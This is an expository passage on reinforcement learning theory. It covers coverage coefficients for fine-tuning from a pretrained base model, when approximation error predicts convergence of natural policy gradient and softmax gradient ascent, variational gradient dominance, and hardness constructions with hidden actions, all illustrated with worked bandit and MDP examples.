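A pretrained language model already gives some probability to good answers, so training can start from its coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study what this is worth. The base model $\pi_{\rm ref}$ receives a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$, which earns a reward between 0 and $R$. The learner maximises the average reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the base model. Its policies are log-linear adjustments of the base model,

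$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)/\tau\big),$$

and the class contains the optimal policy $\pi^\star_\tau$ by assumption, so there is no approximation error. The coverage coefficient is

$$C=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star_\tau(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}.$$

$C$ is a density ratio like the one that multiplies approximation error in the NPG bounds, but it covers only responses because the learner doesn't influence which prompts arrive. It never exceeds $e^{R/\tau}$. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the base model writes the rewarded response with probability 1 in 10,000. With $\tau=0.1$, the optimal policy writes it 69% of the time, so $C$ is about 6,900.

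Foster and colleagues count reward queries and samples drawn from the model separately. Good coverage is not necessary for using few rewards. An earlier exploration method needs only about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ of them whatever $C$ is, though nobody knows how to run it in polynomial time. Coverage does limit computation. With $R=1$ and enough features, any algorithm that queries far fewer rewards than there are responses needs at least on the order of

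$$\min\big\{C,\;e^{1/(2\tau)}\big\}$$

samples from the model in the worst case. In the hard problem, a single hidden response earns the high reward. The learner must either draw from the base model until that response appears or search an exponentially large set of parameters.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, matches this dependence on $C$ up to polynomial factors. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and asks for rewards only when the difference between their features is unfamiliar, by the same kind of test as in PC-PG. The number of these queries stays bounded however many pairs it draws. It then fits a reward model and samples better responses by drawing from the base model and rejecting most of the draws, ignoring the reward model wherever the features are unfamiliar. For $R=1$, the totals are of order

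$$T_{\rm data}=\frac{d^2}{\tau\min\{\epsilon,\tau\}}\quad\text{rewards and}\quad\frac{C}{\tau^2}\,T_{\rm data}^2\quad\text{samples},$$

up to logarithms. With $d=10$, $\tau=\epsilon=0.1$ and $C=6{,}900$, these formulas give 10,000 rewards but $7\times10^{13}$ samples from the model, so polynomial does not yet mean practical.

The policy class can make exploration hard. Foster and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm that queries rewards only for responses drawn from policies $\pi_\theta$ can be efficient in both data and computation. This result covers methods that add an exploration bonus to the training loss and then sample from the trained policy. The class contains the optimal policy, but finding a member that explores well can be computationally hard. SpannerSampling avoids this problem because its exploratory policies lie outside the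 class.

Coverage can also be much better per token than per response. If the base model picks each of 20 correct tokens with probability ½ and the optimal policy always picks them, the ratio of their probabilities is 2 for each token but $2^{20}$, about a million, for the response. A second algorithm, MTSS, depends polynomially on the per-token ratio, although its other polynomial factors are much worse. It assumes that the optimal policy is log-linear at each token and the learner can return to states it has already visited. Language models meet the second assumption because the state is the text so far, and the learner can supply the same prefix again.

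## Whether approximation error decides convergence

For incomplete policy classes, the bounds on natural policy gradient (NPG) limit the gap to the sum of an optimisation error, which vanishes with more updates, and a floor that grows with the approximation or transfer error. A bound with a positive floor cannot prove that a method reaches the best policy, even when it does. The Gaussian policy, for example, had a positive floor when its gap was zero. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* that approximation error is the wrong quantity for predicting whether a policy-gradient method reaches the optimum. Alekh Agarwal, the first author of the 2019 analysis, is a co-author.

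### Three bandits with nearly equal errors

Their examples are bandits, problems with a single state and a fixed average reward for each action. Each example has four actions with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6, and a log-linear policy with two features. Their version of NPG fits the rewards by least squares with equal weight on all four actions and adds $\eta$ times the fitted coefficients to the parameters. This is Q-NPG with $\gamma=0$, exact rewards and uniform data, so the fit is the same at every update.

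In bandit A, the two features of the four actions are $(0,-1,0,2)$ and $(-2,0,1,0)$. They are orthogonal and each has squared length 5, so each weight is the inner product of the feature with the rewards, divided by 5:

$$w_1=\frac{-8+12}{5}=0.8,\qquad w_2=\frac{-18+7}{5}=-2.2.$$

The predicted rewards are then $-2w_2=4.4$, $-w_1=-0.8$, $w_2=-2.2$ and $2w_1=1.6$. Bandits B and C assign the same four feature vectors to different actions. The error in the table is the square root of the sum of squared residuals. "Gradient ascent" means plain softmax policy gradient with exact gradients.

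| Bandit | Features of actions 1 to 4 | Fitted rewards | Error | NPG reaches | Gradient ascent reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,−2), (−1,0), (0,1), (2,0) | 4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6 | 14.2 | 9 | 9 |
| B | (0,−2), (0,1), (−1,0), (2,0) | 4, −2, −1, 2 | 14.3 | 9 | 8 |
| C | (−1,0), (0,−2), (0,1), (2,0) | −0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2 | 14.6 | 8 | 9 |

The errors are almost the same, but the outcomes differ between bandits and between algorithms. The floor in Theorem 6.1 of Agarwal and colleagues is $2\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,\epsilon_{\rm bias}}$. This is twice the error in the table, or about 28 to 29. No policy is more than 3 below the best, so the bound is vacuous for all three.

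### NPG needs only the top of the ranking

Each NPG update adds $\eta\,\hat r(a)$ to the score of action $a$, where $\hat r(a)$ is the fitted reward, so it multiplies the ratio of the probabilities of actions $a$ and $b$ by $e^{\eta(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))}$. Mei and colleagues conclude that NPG converges to the best action from every starting point if and only if that action has the strictly highest fitted reward. The gap in expected reward between the policy and the best action then shrinks exponentially.

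In bandit A, the fit for action 1 is 2.8 above the next highest, so with $\eta=0.2$ each update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.75. In bandit C, the fit puts action 2 ahead of action 1 by 4.2, so NPG converges to a reward of 8. The ranking of the remaining actions does not matter, and NPG succeeds in A and B even though the fit ranks the worst action second. A tie for first place is enough to cause failure. In another example, the fit is $(1,1,-1,-1)$, so the ratio of the probabilities of actions 1 and 2 never changes, and NPG started from the uniform policy ends with a gap of ½.

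The regret lemma is consistent with this result because it keeps the sign of the fitting error. As the policy in bandit A approaches action 1, the error term $\mathrm{err}_t$ goes to zero. In bandit C, $\mathrm{err}_t$ approaches $9.6-4.4=5.2$, the difference between the residuals of actions 1 and 2. The lemma then gives the true gap as $-4.2+5.2=1$. Mei and colleagues point out that $\mathrm{err}_t$ depends on the whole run, while their condition involves only the features and the rewards.

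### How much of the error comes from the reward level

The three errors are nearly equal partly because the features cannot represent the average reward of 7.5. As in the two-state problem, adding a constant feature removes this part of the error without changing the policy class or the path of gradient ascent.

| Bandit | Fitted rewards with the constant feature | Error | Largest single error |
|---|---|---|---|
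| A | 8.9, 8.2, 6.8, 6.1 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| B | 8.5, 7.0, 8.0, 6.5 | 1.58 | 1.0 |
| C | 8.6, 8.2, 7.4, 5.8 | 0.63 | 0.4 |

The fit now ranks action 1 first in all three bandits, so NPG succeeds on each. NPG failed on C earlier because the regression was uncentred.

After the level is removed, the errors differ by a factor of five and are somewhat informative. If every fitted reward is within $e$ of the true reward, the fit can rank one action above a better one only if their true rewards differ by at most $2e$. The top-ranked action's reward is therefore at most $2e$ below the best, and the fit must rank the best action first if its reward exceeds the next by more than $2e$. This gap is 1 in all three bandits, so the largest errors are small enough to guarantee success on A ($2e=0.4$) and C ($2e=0.8$). The condition fails on B ($2e=2$), although NPG succeeds there too.

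Small approximation error thus implies the ranking condition when the actions are well separated, and the additive bound covers the worst ranking that the error allows. The bound is still loose, because with the constant feature Theorem 6.1 gives a floor of 0.63 for bandit A, where the final gap is zero.

### Plain gradient ascent can fail with a perfect fit

Gradient ascent does not solve a regression, so a good fit helps it less directly. With $x_i$ the feature vector of action $i$, the gradient is a sum over pairs of actions:

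$$\sum_{i<j}\pi(i)\,\pi(j)\,\big(r(i)-r(j)\big)\,(x_i-x_j).$$

Each term moves the parameters to favour the better action of a pair over the worse one. Moving along $x_i-x_j$ also changes the scores of all other actions, which can hurt the best one.

Suppose the policy in bandit B mostly plays action 2, occasionally 3 or 4, and almost never 1. The largest terms in the gradient then point along $x_2-x_3=(1,1)$ and $x_2-x_4=(-2,1)$. Both increase the second parameter, and each unit of increase raises the score of action 2 by one and lowers the score of action 1 by two. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) proves that once the second parameter exceeds 1, it never decreases. From then on, action 1 stays less than 5% as probable as action 2.

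Mei and colleagues examined whether the order of the rewards was the cause. In A, the weights $(-1,-1)$ give the scores 2, 1, −1 and −2, which have the same order as the rewards. The weights $(-3,-1)$ also preserve the order in C, but no weights do so in B. If $w$ preserves the order, the inner product of the gradient with $w$ is a sum of positive terms, so the parameters always move further in the direction $w$. If the rewards are also distinct, there is no stationary point at finite parameters, and the policy approaches a single action.

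That action need not be the best one. Mei and colleagues added a condition that each feature vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other, and stated that the two conditions together guarantee convergence to the optimum. Lin and colleagues report that the theorem's authors later found a counterexample. They replace the added condition with a different one. For any actions $i$, $j$ and $k$ such that $i$ is better than both $j$ and $k$,

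$$(x_i-x_j)\cdot(x_{a^\star}-x_k)\ge0,$$

where $a^\star$ is the best action. The inequality must be strict if $i=a^\star$ or $j=k$. It means that favouring $i$ over $j$ never lowers the best action relative to $k$. Together with order preservation, this guarantees convergence from every start for distinct rewards and small enough step sizes.

Bandit A satisfies all of these inequalities. Bandit C violates one, since $(x_1-x_2)\cdot(x_1-x_3)=-1$, so the evidence that gradient ascent succeeds on it comes from a simulation by Mei and colleagues.

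Zero approximation error does not guarantee convergence to the best action either. In one of Lin and colleagues' bandits, three actions have features $(8,0)$, $(2,5)$ and $(2,1)$ and rewards 12, 8 and 4, which the weights $(1.5,1)$ reproduce exactly. If action 2 starts as the most probable, action 3 is second and action 1 has negligible probability, the main term of the gradient points along $x_2-x_3=(0,4)$. Changing the weights by this vector raises the scores of actions 2 and 3 by 20 and 4 and leaves that of action 1 unchanged. Action 1 therefore falls further behind, and gradient ascent never converges to it with any constant step size. NPG does converge to action 1 on the same bandit because its fit to the rewards is exact.

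Zero approximation error is sufficient but not necessary for NPG to converge in a bandit, and neither sufficient nor necessary for gradient ascent. Softmax gradient ascent can therefore fail even when the rewards are exactly linear in the features, a possibility the 2019 analysis had left open.

The conditions for gradient ascent are sufficient but not necessary. In one of Mei and colleagues' simulations, gradient ascent reached the best of six actions even though no linear scores reproduce the order of their rewards. NPG started from the same parameters, but its fit ranks action 2 first. One can calculate from the update rule that the best action, action 1, is the most probable under NPG only between about the 25th and the 60th update.

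Lin and colleagues extend their results to sampled rewards, where each update uses one action and its noisy reward. Under the same conditions, the policy converges to the best action with probability one. For small step sizes, the expected gap falls like $1/T$, with a constant that can be very large if the best action becomes improbable during the run. Convergence also holds for any constant step size, and the average gap late in the run then falls like $\log T/T$.

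### From one state to many

In a bandit with a single feature, order preservation is enough for gradient ascent to converge. Mei and colleagues suggest that in a Markov decision process, preserving the order of the optimal action values in every state might make the optimal policy attract nearby policies. They say convergence from an arbitrary start is unresolved, because a poor policy's action values can rank the actions differently from the optimal ones.

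This difficulty occurs in the two-state problem with states $s_L$ and $s_R$. Under the optimal policy, R has the higher action value in both states, and the single feature that equals 1 for R and 0 for L preserves this order. But under the policy "always L", L has the higher action value in $s_L$, and gradient ascent converges to this policy when the initial probability of R is below 0.325. Preserving the order of the optimal action values therefore does not guarantee convergence to the optimal policy when actions have later consequences.

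No ordering theorem of this kind yet covers full Markov decision processes. Convergence results for these processes still assume that the features represent the action values exactly. One example is the linear rate for entropy-regularised log-linear policies in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*.

### Variational gradient dominance

Sherman, Koren and Mansour take a different approach that works with many states. It replaces the approximation error with a property of the value function over the policy class. A class $\Pi$ satisfies variational gradient dominance with constants $C$ and $\epsilon_{\rm vgd}$ if every policy $\pi$ in it satisfies

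$$\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}V^{\pi'}(\mu)-V^\pi(\mu)\;\le\;C\max_{\bar\pi\in\Pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)\cdot\nabla_\pi V^\pi(\mu)+\epsilon_{\rm vgd}.$$

This is the gradient domination inequality for complete classes, except that the comparator is the best policy in the class and the direction $\bar\pi$ must lead to a member of the class. If no such direction improves the value to first order, the policy is within $\epsilon_{\rm vgd}$ of the best in the class.

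In the shared-parameter class for the two-state problem, the slope is zero and the gap is 2.73 at $p=0.325$, so $\epsilon_{\rm vgd}$ is at least 2.73 for every $C$. Here $\epsilon_{\rm vgd}$ measures an actual failure, since gradient ascent can get stuck at this local optimum. Mirror descent with squared distances has the same local optimum because it takes the same steps as gradient ascent, up to a constant factor in the step size.

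If the policy class is closed under policy improvement, the inequality holds, because the class contains a $\bar\pi$ that plays the best action in every state. The constants are then $C=D/(1-\gamma)$, where $D$ is the distribution mismatch coefficient, and $\epsilon_{\rm vgd}=0$. Sherman and colleagues extend this to classes whose regressions have a small approximation error. One mirror-descent step with a very large step size then produces a nearly greedy policy in the class, which can serve as $\bar\pi$. The resulting $\epsilon_{\rm vgd}$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm approx}}$, as in the older bounds.

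### A problem with a huge floor and no gap

Their example shows that the converse fails. From a central state $s_0$, action $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ and $a_2$ leads to $s_2$. From $s_1$ and $s_2$, both actions lead back to $s_0$. With costs restated as rewards, playing $a_1$ in $s_1$ or $a_2$ in $s_2$ earns 0, and every other step earns 1. The features do not distinguish the states, so every policy in the class plays $a_1$ with the same probability $\alpha$ everywhere.

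Write $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. Starting from $s_0$, a policy misses a reward on every second step with probability $\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2$, so its value is

$$H-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\big(\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2\big).$$

This is concave in $\alpha$ with its maximum at ½. Variational gradient dominance therefore holds with $C=1$ and $\epsilon_{\rm vgd}=0$, and Sherman and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence to the best policy in the class. That policy is about $H/4$ below the unrestricted optimum. (They state $H/2$, but their formulas give a quarter.)

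The class is not closed, because the best response to $\alpha=\tfrac12$ plays $a_2$ in $s_1$ and $a_1$ in $s_2$. The transfer error is also large. The value of $a_1$ is always 1 lower in $s_1$ than in $s_2$, and a single weight has to fit both. The same holds for $a_2$ with the states swapped. For $\gamma=0.99$ the comparator spends about a quarter of its time in each side state, so $\epsilon_{\rm bias}$ is at least about 1/8. The floor in Theorem 6.1 is then about $H$, the largest gap any policy could have.

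Sherman and colleagues compare their result with a bound by Rui Yuan and colleagues for NPG with growing step sizes. That bound also has the mismatch coefficient as a factor, so its floor is at least $10H$ when at most 1% of runs start in the side states.

The step size affects whether NPG converges here, which qualifies this comparison. For $\gamma=0.99$, an update with step size $\eta$ multiplies a small distance from $\alpha=\tfrac12$ by about $1-\eta/2$. With $\eta=1$, the distance halves each time. Once $\eta$ exceeds 4, each update overshoots ½ and lands farther away than it started, so the growing steps that the older bound requires drive the policy away from ½. At $\alpha=0$ or 1, the gap to the best policy in the class is about $H/4$. The older floor is still 40 times too large, but it applies to a method that fails on this problem. Policy iteration, the limit of very large steps,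 also fails to converge here.

### Rates without closure

For convex classes, Sherman and colleagues prove that mirror descent with squared distances has a gap to the best policy in the class of order

$$\frac{C^2|\mathcal A|^{3/2}H^3}{K^{2/3}}+\big(C+|\mathcal A|H^2K^{1/6}\big)\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm stat}}+\epsilon_{\rm vgd}$$

after $K$ updates, where $\epsilon_{\rm stat}$ bounds the errors of the critic and of each policy update. With an entropy regulariser, which gives the Kullback–Leibler penalty of NPG, the first term shrinks only like $K^{-2/7}$. Halving it then takes 11 times as many updates instead of 2.8. The coefficient of $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\rm stat}}$ grows with $K$ in both cases, so a longer run needs more accurate updates.

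Unlike the 2019 bound for projected gradient ascent, these bounds do not depend on the number of states, because Sherman and colleagues average the squared difference between two policies over the states the current policy visits. But the policies must explore by taking a uniformly random action with small probability.

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) adds sample-complexity bounds and three more algorithms. "Agnostic" means the policy class need not contain an optimal policy.

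| Method | Optimisation term | Convex class required | Policies in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, squared distance | $K^{-2/3}$ | yes | at most 2 |
| Steepest descent policy optimisation | $K^{-2/3}$ | yes | at most 2 |
| Conservative policy iteration | $K^{-1}$ | no | all |
| Doubly approximate conservative policy iteration | $K^{-2/3}$ | yes | at most 2 |

Conservative policy iteration improves on the classical $K^{-1/2}$ rate by using mixing weights that shrink like $1/k$ at step $k$ instead of choosing them greedily. The doubly approximate version replaces the growing mixture of policies with a single network that imitates it.

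Convexity is a strong requirement, and the bandits of Mei and colleagues show why the theorems need it. With one state, the value is linear in the action probabilities, so any class satisfies variational gradient dominance with $C=1$ and $\epsilon_{\rm vgd}=0$. That includes the log-linear class in bandit B, where gradient ascent gets stuck. This class comes arbitrarily close to playing each of the four actions with certainty, but it does not contain all mixtures of them, so it is not convex and the mirror-descent theorem does not apply. The analysis of conservative policy iteration allows nonconvex classes, but it assumes that the algorithm can find the best policy in the class for a linear objective, which in a bandit is the original problem.

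Sherman and colleagues also estimated $C$ while training neural policies in four standard test environments, with ten random seeds each. The estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. However, they measured each gap against the value the run eventually reached, so the estimate can be close to 1 even at a bad local optimum. In the shared-parameter class, for instance, a run that descends to "always L" would give the estimate $(3.9-6p)/(3.9-12p)$, which is 1.8 at $p=0.2$, 1.2 at $p=0.1$, and approaches 1 at the bad optimum. All runs in the two simpler environments, Cartpole and Acrobot, reached the global optimum, but local optima occurred in the two harder ones, which are simplified Atari games.

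### Local optima and hidden actions

These examples show that a large approximation error can be harmless, but some structural assumption is still necessary. Mei and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Minmin Chen and colleagues showing that a log-linear policy in a bandit can have exponentially many suboptimal local maxima.

The following construction shows how suboptimal local maxima can arise. Suppose each action is a string of $d$ binary choices, and the features are those choices, coded as $+1$ or $-1$. A log-linear policy with these features makes each choice independently. Strings with an odd number of $+1$s earn a reward of 0, and strings with an even number earn ½, except for one even string that earns 1. Changing any single choice in an even string makes it odd, so the reward drops to 0. Every policy that plays an even string with near certainty is therefore in the basin of a local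 maximum. With 20 features there are 524,288 such maxima, and only one is optimal.

Even a small approximation error can make learning hard for every algorithm. Suppose $N$ actions have feature vectors of length 1 whose pairwise inner products are at most $\tau$ in absolute value. One hidden action has reward 1, and all others have reward 0. If the weights equal the hidden action's feature vector, the prediction is exact for that action and wrong by at most $\tau$ for the others. But trying any other action shows only that it is not the hidden one, so a learner needs about $N/2$ trials on average. In $d$ dimensions, random sign vectors scaled to length 1 allow $N$ to be as large as $e^{d\tau^2/4}$. With $d=2{,}000$ and $\tau=0.2$, that is about 485 million actions.

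Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang used this idea in 2019. They placed the actions at the leaves of a binary tree of depth $H$ and showed that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ runs, even if linear features approximate the action values of every policy with error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$.

In a reply, Van Roy and Dong reconciled the result with earlier positive results for similar problems. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz proved in 2020 that a learner who tries a few well-chosen actions can always find one whose gap is of order $\tau\sqrt d$. This does not conflict with the example, where $\tau\sqrt d$ is 8.9 and exceeds the largest possible gap. The guarantee becomes useful when $\tau$ is well below $1/\sqrt d$, but the construction then allows only one action, since $e^{d\tau^2/4}$ is below 1.3. The NPG floor for approximately linear problems has the same factor of $\sqrt d$ if runs can start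 from the distribution that makes the relative condition number at most $d$.

The hidden-action problem also shows that the ordering theorem has little bearing on learning. For random feature vectors, a least-squares fit to all the rewards almost certainly ranks the hidden action first, because its features match the fitted weights best. NPG with exact rewards therefore converges to it. But without the hidden action's reward, every observed reward is zero, and so is the fit. The learner therefore still has to find the action by trial, even though the theorem's condition holds.

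Mei and colleagues note that checking their condition takes the same information as calculating the approximation error. In a bandit, that information is all the rewards, and anyone who has it can pick the best action directly. An upper bound on the approximation error can be derived from the problem's structure before training, for example by proving that the rewards and transitions are nearly linear in the features. Such a bound limits the loss without identifying the best action. The limit on the loss has to hold for every ranking consistent with the error, so it can be far too pessimistic for a particular problem, and a large floor is not evidence that the method will fail.
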